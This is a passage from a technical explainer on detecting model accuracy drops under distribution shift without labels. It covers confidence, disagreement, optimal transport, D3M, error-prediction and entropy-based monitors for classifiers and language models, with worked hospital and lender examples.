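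Difference of confidences corrects for overconfidence by subtracting the fall in mean confidence from the validation accuracy, which gives 90 − (92 − 86) = 84 percent. The correction works if the classifier is still overconfident by exactly two points after the shift. This is doubtful for a large shift, since calibration got worse in Ovadia and colleagues' experiments as the distortions grew stronger.

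Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The hospital finds the confidence level that 10 percent of validation scans fall below, to match the classifier's 10 percent error rate. If 18 percent of live scans fall below the same level, the estimated accuracy is 82 percent.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated accuracy | Correct if |
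|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Mean live confidence | 86% | Confidence matches accuracy on live scans |
| Difference of confidences | 90 − (92 − 86) | 84% | Overconfidence is still 2 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | 100 − 18 | 82% | Mistakes above the threshold still equal right answers below it |

The threshold doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Suppose the classifier got 60 of the 100 validation scans below the threshold wrong and 40 right, and made another 40 mistakes above it. The 40 right answers below the threshold offset the 40 mistakes above it, so the number of scans below the threshold still equals the total number of mistakes. The estimate is wrong if these two groups differ in size on live data. Suppose 180 of 1,000 live scans are below the threshold, and the classifier gets 100 of them wrong and 80 right. If it makes only 50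 mistakes above the threshold, it makes 150 in total. The accuracy is then 85 percent, and the estimate of 82 percent is too low.

The choice of method can determine whether the shift triggers an alarm. If the hospital tolerates a loss of 5 points, the loss estimated from average confidence is within that limit, while the other two estimates exceed it.

The threshold can also apply to entropy or, for a language model, to a summary of its token entropies. With two classes, entropy and confidence give the same estimate.

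### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Even someone who knew the reference distribution of inputs and labels, and the live distribution of inputs, would need an assumption that determines how live inputs relate to their labels.

The proof starts from two different relations between inputs and labels, A and B, that both fit everything that is known. Label 1 is more common under A than under B on one group of inputs, and less common on a second group. A classifier that predicts 0 on the first group and 1 on the second makes more mistakes if A is true than if B is true. The unlabelled data are the same either way, so any method gives the same accuracy estimate in both cases, and that estimate is wrong in at least one of them.

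A simplified version of the hospital's classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose a disease leaves a shadow on the scans of half the people who have it and never on the scans of healthy people. The classifier predicts "ill" when it finds a shadow. Of 1,000 validation patients, 200 are ill, and 100 of those have shadows. The classifier therefore misses 100 ill patients and is right 90 percent of the time. This month, 200 of 1,000 scans have shadows.

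The disease may have become twice as common, which is label shift, or other clinics may be referring more patients with visible shadows, which is covariate shift. Under covariate shift, a patient with a clear scan still has a 100 in 900 chance of being ill.

| | Disease twice as common | More referrals with shadows |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with shadows / clear scans | 200 / 800 | 200 / 800 |
| Ill patients with clear scans | 200 | 89 |
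| Accuracy | 80% | 91% |

The scans are the same in both columns, but accuracy falls in one and rises in the other. Suppose the classifier was perfectly calibrated on the validation data, with 100 percent confidence on scans with shadows and 89 percent on clear scans. Its average confidence would then be 91 percent in both columns, which is 11 points above its actual accuracy if the disease has spread.

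If the hospital knew which type of shift had occurred, it could estimate accuracy by reweighting the model's mistakes on its validation data. Under covariate shift, each mistake counts for more if inputs like it have become more common. This works only if every kind of live input also appeared in the validation data. Under label shift, each mistake counts for more if its class has become more common. The hospital can estimate the class frequencies from the mix of scans.

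Garg and colleagues use a similar example but, because of a sign error in their proof, wrongly state that every classifier's accuracy under covariate shift differs from its accuracy under label shift. For instance, if the two classes were equally common in the reference data and mirror images of each other, a classifier that treats them symmetrically would have the same accuracy under both types of shift. The impossibility result still holds because it requires only one classifier whose accuracy differs.

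### Disagreement between copies of a model

Another way to estimate accuracy is to train a second copy of the model on the same data, with a different random starting point or data order, and count how often the two disagree. If the hospital's two copies disagree on 15 percent of live scans, the estimated accuracy is 85 percent.

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the rate at which two copies of a model disagreed was close to their error rate on three standard image datasets. When both copies were trained on the same data, the error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so 15 percent disagreement would imply an error rate of 15 to 20 percent. This relationship isn't guaranteed, because two models that each have a 15 percent error rate could disagree on anything from 0 to 30 percent of inputs, depending on how much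 their mistakes overlap.

They prove that the two rates are equal on average if a large collection of such copies is calibrated. Consider the scans that 90 percent of copies call healthy. If the collection is calibrated, 90 percent of those patients really are healthy. The chance that a randomly chosen copy is wrong about one of them is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent

The same sum gives the chance that two randomly chosen copies disagree. Under calibration, the true label is as likely to be "healthy" as a randomly chosen copy's prediction is, so comparing a copy with the truth is like comparing it with another copy.

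The method fails when the copies share a mistake. If 99 percent of copies call each patient in a group healthy, but only 60 percent of those patients are healthy, two copies disagree on about 2 percent of the scans, while a typical copy is wrong on about 40 percent.

Jiang and colleagues also tested pairs of models on photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. With pretrained models, disagreement roughly matched error in nine of the twelve combinations of different training and test styles. The exceptions were models trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and models trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the calibration of such a collection of models can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when an operator most needs the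 estimate. Checking the calibration on new data would require labels.

### How accurate the estimates are

Garg and colleagues compared these methods on many image and text datasets, after calibrating each model on validation data with temperature scaling. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. Average thresholded confidence used entropy as its score.

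| Live data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Newly collected photographs (ImageNet) | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Digits from other collections | 14.8 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Animals, same subgroups as in training | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
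| Animals, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Average thresholded confidence did best in every row. On most datasets, its error was small enough for a tolerance of 5 points to be meaningful. Calibration greatly helped the simpler methods. On the newly collected photographs, it reduced the error of average confidence from 18 points to 6.

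Every method was much worse at estimating accuracy on new subgroups. In these tests, the classes stayed the same but contained kinds of animal or object that were absent from the training data, as if a "dog" class contained different breeds. An estimate that is off by 11 or 18 points is too inaccurate to detect a 5-point drop in accuracy.

One remedy is to fit a line relating estimated accuracy to true accuracy on other shifted datasets that have labels. On the animal data, the difference-of-confidences method had an error of 24 points on new subgroups, which fell to 13 with a line fitted to shifts within the familiar subgroups. Average thresholded confidence had an error of 10 points in the same comparison without a fitted line.

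Garg and colleagues also studied a toy problem to find out when the threshold is reliable. The model in this problem uses one feature that determines the label and another that is only correlated with it. They prove that, with enough data, average thresholded confidence estimates accuracy correctly however much that correlation changes. If the range of the determining feature narrows instead, the method overestimates accuracy.

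### Fixing the class frequencies

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why average confidence tends to be too high. Averaging confidence in effect compares the model's probabilities with its own predicted labels. No other labels are closer to those probabilities, so the comparison gives the lowest possible error.

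Their alternative, probabilistic optimal transport, takes a set of labels with the same class frequencies as the reference data and assigns them to the live inputs so that the model's average probability for the assigned labels is as high as possible. The estimated error is one minus that average.

Suppose a new scanner makes shadows too faint for the hospital's classifier to find, so it gives all 1,000 patients a 95 percent probability of being healthy. If 200 of them are ill, as in the validation data, its true accuracy is 80 percent. Average confidence gives 95 percent. Optimal transport has to assign 200 "ill" labels at a cost of 0.95 each and 800 "healthy" labels at a cost of 0.05 each, so the estimated error is

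(200 × 0.95 + 800 × 0.05) / 1,000 = 23 percent

The estimated accuracy is therefore 77 percent, much closer to the truth. Zang and colleagues prove that, if the class frequencies are unchanged, the estimated error is at least half the gap between the predicted and true class frequencies. Here the gap is 20 points, so the estimated error can't be below 10 percent, while an estimate based on average confidence has no such minimum.

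They tested the method on radar recordings of ships and buoys off the Chinese coast, where waves create interference, or clutter, that changes with the weather. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and tested each on the 70 others. Average confidence estimated accuracy less well when the frequencies of a detector's predicted labels were further from the true class frequencies. The error of optimal transport did not grow in this way, and most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy.

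The table shows the average estimation error in percentage points, with each band of true error rates weighted equally. This weighting heavily penalizes the confidence-based methods, which did worst when the detectors had high error rates. The thresholded version of optimal transport counts the labels whose transport cost exceeds a threshold set on validation data.

| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
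|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Difference of confidences | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| Average thresholded confidence (entropy) | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Optimal transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Optimal transport, thresholded | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The advantage depends on the class frequencies staying nearly the same, which Zang and colleagues assume for their radar data. If the disease became twice as common and a perfect classifier found all 400 ill patients, optimal transport would still have only 200 "ill" labels to assign. It would estimate the error at 20 percent when the true error was zero. The method therefore suits a radar operator who expects the clutter to change but not the mix of targets, and would suit a hospital less well during an epidemic.

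### Comparing live disagreement with held-out disagreement

An operator who only needs an alarm doesn't have to estimate accuracy. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, introduced D3M, which raises an alarm when disagreement on live data is unusually high. It has three steps:

1. Train the model with a last layer that produces a range of plausible class scores for each input, instead of one fixed set. The model's ordinary prediction comes from averaging over this range.
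2. Draw 1,000 batches of held-out reference inputs. For each batch, sample 5,000 alternative sets of predictions, measure how often each set disagrees with the ordinary predictions, and record the highest rate.
3. Do the same for a live batch, and raise an alarm if its highest rate exceeds, for example, 90 percent of the recorded ones.

If 90 percent of the hospital's held-out batches have a highest disagreement rate of 30 percent or less, a live batch with a rate of 36 percent sets off the alarm. Neither disagreement rate is an estimate of the error rate, because the method is designed to find the largest disagreement.

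D3M needs no training data after deployment, which helps if privacy rules prevent a hospital from keeping patient records alongside the model. An earlier method, Detectron, does need that data, because during monitoring it trains new models to agree with the original model on training data and disagree with it on live data. On tissue images, Detectron's calibration took at least 15 times as much computation as D3M's.

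Nguyen, Shui and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of D3M. This version searches all the models that are about as accurate on reference data as the deployed model for the one that disagrees with it most. If this greatest disagreement is higher on live data than on reference data, the method detects the shift with high probability once the live batch is large enough. If it is the same or lower, the false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level, given enough training data. But a harmful shift can also leave the greatest disagreement the same or lower, and the method then detects it at only about the false-alarm rate, however many inputs arrive.

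The proofs also assume that the rule determining every label has no noise and stays the same after deployment. The practical version of D3M samples alternatives instead of searching for the most extreme one. On two datasets, the sampled predictions that disagreed most were less accurate than the idealised method allows, so the guarantees apply only approximately.

In the experiments, the models lost about 11 points of accuracy on heart-disease records from different hospitals, 13 on a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and 5 on tissue images from a new hospital. The table shows how often four detectors raised an alarm on batches of 50 live inputs, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10 percent.

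| Detector | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS test on class probabilities | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| KS test on the entropy of an ensemble | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

With batches of 200, D3M detected at least 99 percent of the shifts on all three datasets. With small batches, its results varied widely from one training run to the next, especially on heart disease. A classifier trained to tell old data from new detected the shift in 98 percent of the heart-disease batches but only 4 percent of the photograph batches.

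D3M's figures are probably optimistic. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well they detected the shifts being tested, which an operator could not do in advance. They also discarded runs in which more than 10 percent of unshifted batches set off an alarm. An operator can run this second check on fresh validation data and recalibrate if the false-alarm rate is too high.

### Learning to predict the model's mistakes

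A model may predict labels badly for some groups of inputs, while another model can easily learn which groups those are. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* to adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule for harmful shifts to unlabelled data. They train a second model on labelled reference data to predict the first model's errors, then monitor how many live inputs it flags as likely errors.

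The second model doesn't need to be very accurate. Amoukou and colleagues use a separate part of the labelled data to set the cutoff for a flag, so that it catches as many real errors as possible while fewer than 20 percent of flags are wrong.

Suppose the hospital's second model flags 70 of 1,000 validation scans. The classifier got 100 of the 1,000 scans wrong, and 60 of those were flagged. The other 10 flags were mistaken, which is 1 percent of all scans. This month the second model flags 15 percent of scans. If mistaken flags still make up at most 1 percent of all scans, the classifier got at least 14 percent wrong, and its accuracy is at most 86 percent.

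A cautious alarm compares the 14 percent with the overall reference error rate of 10 percent. A more sensitive one compares it with the 6 percent of reference scans that were both flagged and wrong. Both then subtract margins for chance and apply the operator's tolerance, as Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule does.

The guarantee assumes that the share of mistaken flags does not rise. If the hospital receives more scans that look difficult but that the classifier gets right, the second model may flag them and cause a false alarm. In the experiments, the assumption held only about half the time. When it failed, the share usually rose by less than 1 percentage point, which the operator could allow for with a slightly larger tolerance.

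Amoukou and colleagues tested the sensitive version on more than 7,000 artificial shifts in data on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. They removed most examples of a subgroup from the training data and gradually brought them back. They ran the same test with the true errors to decide which shifts were harmful. The method detected 83 percent of the harmful shifts, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. A simpler method, which tracked the average predicted error, detected 67 percent, and 41 percent of its alarms were false.

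They also trained a separate income classifier for each US state on census data from 2014, then applied it to other states and to later years. The method detected 48 percent of harmful shifts, and 2 percent of its alarms were false. Its alarms came on average about 430 people after the shift began. Tracking the average predicted error detected only 1 percent of harmful shifts.

### False alarms on harmless shifts

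Disagreement between models can rise even when one of them makes no mistakes. Amoukou and colleagues give the example of a classifier that perfectly separates two classes with a line. The data then move into a new region, where the classifier is still right. The training data don't determine where the line should run in that region, so another model can match the original on the old data and disagree with it on the new data.

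They compared their method with Detectron on the health data, using the same kind of artificial shifts.

| Live inputs seen | Detectron: harmful shifts detected | Detectron: alarms that were false | Predicted mistakes: harmful shifts detected | Predicted mistakes: alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 96% | 61% | 40% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 60% | 63% | 2% |
| 8,593 | 98% | 60% | 74% | 4% |

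No shift began before input 1,300, so any alarm in the first 1,000 inputs was false. Detectron raised a false alarm within those inputs in 1,493 of 1,700 trials, while the method based on predicted mistakes raised none. Detectron would suit an operator who can easily investigate alarms and must not miss a failure. An operator who shuts down the model after each alarm would probably prefer a method with fewer false alarms, even if it missed more shifts.

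D3M's guarantee doesn't rule out this kind of false alarm. It applies when no equally good model could disagree more on the new data, but in the perfect classifier example, such a model could exist. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues note that if the range of possible models is very flexible, most shifts count as deteriorating under their definition.

D3M still did well on a harmless shift in real data. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to train a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained it on data from before 2018, and it performed about as well in later periods, including the COVID-19 pandemic. D3M raised few alarms in those periods, fewer than two tests that measure how far the inputs have moved. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the test data, performance fell clearly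 and every method detected the change. The study did not compare D3M with methods that predict a model's mistakes, so it doesn't show which gives fewer false alarms.

### Shifts that defeat every method

Like every label-free statistic, these methods can't detect pure concept shift. Every estimate stays at its old value while accuracy falls.

Confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs can have the same effect. Suppose that in every 1,000 patients, a new scanner causes the hospital's classifier to mistake 100 more ill patients for healthy ones and 100 more healthy patients for ill ones, with its usual confidence. Accuracy falls by 20 points, but the mean confidence and the share of scans below the threshold don't change. Optimal transport doesn't detect the drop either, because the extra mistakes cancel out in the predicted class frequencies. Other copies trained on the old scans may make the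 same mistakes, and the second model has learned only which of the old scans were hard. A test on the images themselves could detect the new scanner, but the hospital would need labels for some of the new scans to measure the drop in accuracy.

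## Applying the signals to language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, much as a classifier gives one to every class, so all three signals also apply to text. Prediction error is the model's loss on incoming text. Entropy is calculated for each token of the answer, which gives a sequence of values. Perturbation sensitivity is how much the output changes when the prompt is reworded or a list of options is reordered.

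### Loss on incoming text

Suppose the lender also uses a language model to answer customers' messages. The lender can run each message through the model and record the probability p that the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. The token's loss is −log p. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, their losses are 0.69 and 1.39 nats, and the average is 1.04. Perplexity, a common way to report this average, is e raised to the average loss, here 2.8.

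The lender can measure this kind of prediction error immediately, because the message already contains every token the model predicts. A high loss suggests that the text is unlike the training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) used perplexity for this purpose and checked it on OLMo, a model with public training data. The perplexity of a statement was closely related to how often its word sequences appeared in that data.

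Perplexity can change very little when real prompts shift. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one group of prompts and tested them on prompts from later months, other kinds of users or other places. The perplexity of the new prompts stayed close to that for random splits of the data. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the models had already been trained on so much text that few prompts were hard to predict.

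MAUVE, a measure that compares numerical summaries of two sets of texts, separated the groups better. Its score is near 1 for similar sets and near 0 for very different ones. It averaged 0.96 for random splits, 0.54 for prompts from different months, 0.61 for different kinds of user and 0.05 for different places. The score for places may partly reflect language, since one example prompt from Paris is in French, although the study was meant to cover only English.

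MAUVE was still a poor guide to how much a shift hurt the quality of a model's answers. A judge model compared each tested model's answers with those of a second model trained on prompts like the new ones. On prompts from later months, the tested model lost 44 percent of comparisons and won 37 percent. On prompts from different kinds of user, where MAUVE showed a slightly smaller shift, the tested model lost 87 percent and won 2 percent.

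### Why low loss does not mean a correct answer

Loss on a prompt measures how well the model predicts the text of the question. "What is the fee for using my card abroad?" is an ordinary sentence with a low loss, but if the lender changed the fee last week, the model may give the old one. This is concept shift, and it doesn't change the loss on the question. A message full of typing errors has a high loss, yet the model may answer it correctly.

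Low loss on an answer does not guarantee that the answer is accurate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared the perplexity of generated texts with their factual accuracy and found that lower perplexity did not predict higher accuracy, and that some fluent texts were mostly wrong.

Averaging over a long text can also hide a decisive mistake. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied models that copy strings of 0s and 1s in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. Suppose the string is 999 0s followed by a 1, and the model gives each 0 a probability of 0.999 but the 1 a probability of only 0.001. It therefore writes a 0 in place of the 1. The last token has a loss of 6.9, but the average loss is only 0.008 and the perplexity is 1.008, just above the minimum of 1.

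Veličković and colleagues prove that this problem affects a broad class of language models. If such a model can confidently copy an endless string cut off at any length, it copies some other strings wrongly with almost the same average loss. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, showed the same trend on long strings of zeros, though with some noise.

### Entropy for each token

Interfaces that report token probabilities often give only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The lender can then calculate a truncated entropy by summing −p log p over those 20.

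To keep the arithmetic short, suppose an interface reports only the top three and the answer has two tokens.

| | Top three probabilities | Terms | Truncated entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.095 + 0.150 + 0.105 | 0.35 nats |
| Second token | 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.230 | 0.96 nats |

The answer has a mean entropy of 0.65 nats, a maximum of 0.96 and a sum of 1.31. The maximum can reveal a single high-entropy word in a long, otherwise routine answer, where the mean would dilute it. The sum grows with the length of the answer.

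Truncation matters most when the model spreads its probability widely. A model that gave 1,000 tokens equal probability would have a full entropy of 6.9 nats but a top-20 entropy of only 0.14, lower than that of either token in the table. Such extreme cases seem rare. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) recalculated one model's entropies from its whole vocabulary, which typically changed the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers by about 0.002.

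### Estimating accuracy from token entropy

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested nine open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten benchmarks of science and mathematics questions. The models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, and another language model checked the answer against a reference. People reviewed 1,000 of these verdicts and agreed with 99 percent of them.

No single summary of the entropies worked best everywhere. On a set of competition problems, mean entropy separated Llama 3.1 8B's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56, while the sum reached 0.89. For Phi-3.5-mini on the same problems, the mean reached 0.73 and the sum 0.82. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro therefore trained a classifier on ten summaries, including the mean, the maximum and several percentiles, to predict the probability that an answer was right. They averaged these probabilities over a benchmark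 to estimate the model's accuracy.

They trained the classifier on labelled answers from two benchmarks and estimated accuracy on the other eight. The table shows the average error for two choices of training data. The last column shows the correlation between the entropy-based estimates and a judge model's scores in a separate test on user conversations.

| Model | Error, trained on an easy and a hard benchmark | Error, trained on two of medium difficulty | Correlation with judge |
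|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 points | 9 points | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 13 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 | 13 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 14 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15 | 19 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13 | 17 | 0.54 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8 | 13 | 0.22 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 7 | 12 | −0.22 |

The easy-and-hard pair worked better for every model, probably because it gave the classifier many examples of both success and failure. Still, only Phi-3.5-mini's error was small enough for a tolerance of 5 points. Estimated and true accuracy correlated strongly (0.83 to 0.99), but the benchmarks vary so much in difficulty that ranking them is easier than detecting a drop of a few points.

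Average thresholded confidence, a much simpler method, did as well as the classifier or better when applied to the highest token entropy in each answer. Its median error across all the choices of training benchmarks was 8 points, compared with 13 for the classifier. With the easy-and-hard pair, both had a median error of 9. But the threshold method needs answers that are simply right or wrong, while a classifier-style model can also learn from graded scores.

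For open conversations, an operator has graded scores. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used a judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, to score responses to real user prompts in 11 categories from 1 to 10. They trained an estimator on ten categories and used it to estimate the average score in the eleventh, repeating this for each category. The estimates tracked the judge's scores for only four of the nine models. For the other five, the data were consistent with zero correlation. With only 11 categories, even the good results are imprecise. For example, the 95 percent confidence interval for Gemma 3 4B's correlation runs from 0.37 to 0.94.

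For the four successful models, categories with higher mean entropy got better scores, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.94. But on the science and mathematics questions, wrong answers usually had higher entropy than right ones. This is probably because creative tasks allow many good next words, so high entropy there doesn't suggest that the answer is wrong. If the lender's customers began asking for help with letters instead of interest calculations, entropy could rise while the answers improved.

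The judge's scores are also an imperfect measure of quality, since judges of this kind tend to reward long responses. A monitor trained on the scores will reproduce their biases. Length alone did not explain the results, though. Its correlation with the scores was 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B but at most 0.37 for the other three successful models.

### Why averages can be accurate when single judgements are poor

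Suppose the classifier gives each of 1,000 answers a 70 percent chance of being right, and 700 of them are right. Its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score, but its estimate of accuracy is exact. Overestimates for some answers also offset underestimates for others in the average. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found that the classifier's AUROC on a benchmark explained at most 10 percent of the variation in how well it estimated accuracy there.

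Averaging can't remove an error that all the answers share. If customers start asking about a new product, and answers that the classifier rates 70 percent likely to be right are right only half the time, the estimated accuracy will be 20 points too high however many answers the lender collects. Estimates from small groups of answers also have random error, as those from small batches of finished loans did.

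### Reordering options and monitoring a stream

To measure perturbation sensitivity, the lender could send the model two wordings of a question, such as "Why was I charged twice?" and "Why are there two charges?", and compare the answers. Free-text answers are hard to compare because two with different wording may mean the same thing. The comparison is simpler when the model picks from a list, such as the departments a message could be sent to. The lender could also test whether the model's choice stays the same when the departments are reordered, as it should.

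The monitor in *SHIFT-JEV* rotates the list of options, adds up how much each option's probability changes, and halves the total to get a distance. If the options are three departments with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before the rotation and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 after it, the distance is 0.2. The monitor combines this distance with entropy, confidence, the margin between the top two options and other measures into a risk score trained to predict mistakes.

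Rotation doubles the computation, so the researchers used it only with their 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and not with the 4-billion-parameter one. It added little, since leaving it out worsened a measure of how well the score ranked mistakes from 0.227 to 0.231, about as much as the measure varied between training runs. In Kalita and Singh's image tests, combining sensitivity with confidence also usually helped little.

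The monitor uses three detectors on the stream of decisions:

- CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up how far each score is above its usual level, minus a small allowance, and returns to zero whenever the total would become negative.
- A KS test checks a window of recent scores.
- A chi-squared test checks the counts of predicted labels.

The researchers simulated 200 streams without a shift and set each alarm threshold so that at most 5 percent of them triggered a false alarm. They then tested the detectors on streams of 200 ordinary decisions followed by 200 shifted ones. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of streams with an alarm, first for the smaller model and then the larger one.

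| Detector | New subject matter | Requests outside the list | Class frequencies | Changed options | No shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on entropy | 33 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 5 | 4 / 4 |
| CUSUM on confidence | 98 / 97 | 98 / 94 | 0 / 0 | 34 / 8 | 2 / 5 |
| CUSUM on risk score | 99 / 97 | 100 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 36 / 20 | 7 / 3 |
| KS test on risk score | 97 / 99 | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 31 / 33 | 3 / 7 |
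| Chi-squared test on labels | 97 / 94 | 94 / 98 | 95 / 99 | 70 / 64 | 6 / 10 |

The last column comes from 50 new streams per model. The 10 percent for the label test is five of those streams, and five or more would occur about one time in ten even if the true rate were 5 percent. The thresholds limit false alarms only within a short stream.

Entropy did far worse than confidence, possibly because the monitor divides entropy by its maximum possible value for the number of options. For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to four options, its normalised entropy is 0.68. If the list grows to 77 options and the model gives one of them 0.4 and six others 0.1 each, confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.4, but normalised entropy also falls, to 0.40.

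Only the label test detected changes in class frequency, and it took about 36 decisions. Those changes lowered the larger model's accuracy by at most 4 points, whereas banking questions with 77 possible answers lowered it from 91 to 56 percent. The label test detected nearly all of both kinds of shift, so the alarms would not have shown how much accuracy had fallen.

### Betting on the text itself

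A monitor can also ignore token probabilities and read the text. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* applies the e-detector to either a model's inputs or its outputs. Its bettor doesn't need to know in advance what kind of change to look for. After each text it does the following:

1. Turn the texts seen so far into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their content.
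2. Guess when a change might have happened, and train a classifier to tell texts before that point from texts after it.
3. Score the next text with this classifier, and subtract the average score of 30 reference texts to get the return r.
4. Update the wealth M to (1 + M) × (1 + 0.5r), where the added 1 is the new dollar staked at each step.

If new texts score 0.8 and the reference texts average 0.4, each step multiplies the wealth by 1.2. Starting from nothing, the wealth passes an alarm threshold of 300 after 22 texts. Because the reference set is small, the e-detector's guarantee about false alarms is only approximate. In simulations, 30 reference texts were enough, but with 10, false alarms came too early when the target was an average of 10,000 texts before the first false alarm.

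In another version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions about the texts, and the monitor bets on the answers. The researchers tested it using restaurant reviews as the incoming text, raising the share that mentioned ambiance from 52 to 88 percent. The monitor soon found questions such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere, and it detected the shift only slightly more slowly than a monitor that was given the shift in advance.

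They also tested the method on outputs, using notes that an AI system had drafted for doctors in a rheumatology department. The monitor tracked the differences between each draft and the version the doctor signed. These differences are people's corrections, which are closer to true labels than entropy is. After a known update to the drafting system, the embedding version detected the change sooner than the version with questions, because the update had changed the whole structure of the notes. The questions were more informative, showing for instance that doctors were removing less unnecessary content. Many doctors said the drafts had improved, so a welcome change had triggered the alarm.

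Asking the questions cost a median of $2.26 for each stream of reviews and $13.59 for each stream of medical notes, with a few hundred texts per stream. The bettor also can't raise an alarm until it has enough data to train its first classifier, which took 30 reviews or 75 notes.

### Hidden probabilities, settings and reasoning

If an interface returns only text, the lender can still count predicted labels or monitor embeddings, and it can estimate entropy by asking the same question several times. If the model returns "billing" in seven of ten runs and "fraud" in the other three, the estimated entropy is 0.61 nats. This estimate requires ten model calls instead of one. For free text, *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) points to semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty across several sampled answers instead of within one.

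A change in sampling settings can look like a distribution shift. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Veličković and colleagues explain that a temperature of θ raises each probability to the power 1/θ, then rescales them to add up to 1. With θ = 0.5, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06, and the entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.22 nats. An operator who lowers the temperature would see this fall if the interface reports probabilities after the adjustment. If it reports them before the adjustment, the entropies can still change because the model will write different text. New instructions or a new answer format can also look like a shift, so the operator should collect new reference data after any such change. A provider may also replace a hosted model without notice.

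Reasoning models add a further complication because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps often state the answer before the model gives it, so the final answer's tokens have probabilities close to 1 whether or not the answer is right. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that take images and text, and found that confidence in the final answer rose as the reasoning went on, at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers.

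The entropy of a model's reasoning can be more useful than the entropy of its answer. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found many of the high-entropy tokens in words such as "maybe" and "perhaps", at points where the model could have taken a different path. In *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), the entropy of a Qwen model's answers identified hallucinations no better than guessing, scoring 0.49, while the entropy of its reasoning scored 0.65. For a GLM model, the answers scored 0.72 and the reasoning 0.76. If a provider hides the reasoning, the operator has only the weaker signal from the answers.

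A monitor with full access to a model's reasoning can still miss some failures. For example, a model can get stuck repeating a phrase while assigning each repetition a probability near 1. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that entropy alone can't reliably detect these loops. A detector that also checked for repeated text caught all of them, but only in artificial streams built to test this point.

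### From small open models to larger ones

The largest model in *Entropy Sentinel* had 20 billion parameters and the largest in *SHIFT-JEV* had 4 billion, far fewer than the largest current models. The results show no trend with size that an operator could extrapolate to larger models. GPT-OSS 20B, the largest of the nine models in *Entropy Sentinel*, had the least accurate estimates. On competition problems, the highest token entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.92 for Qwen3 4B but only 0.54 for Qwen3 8B.

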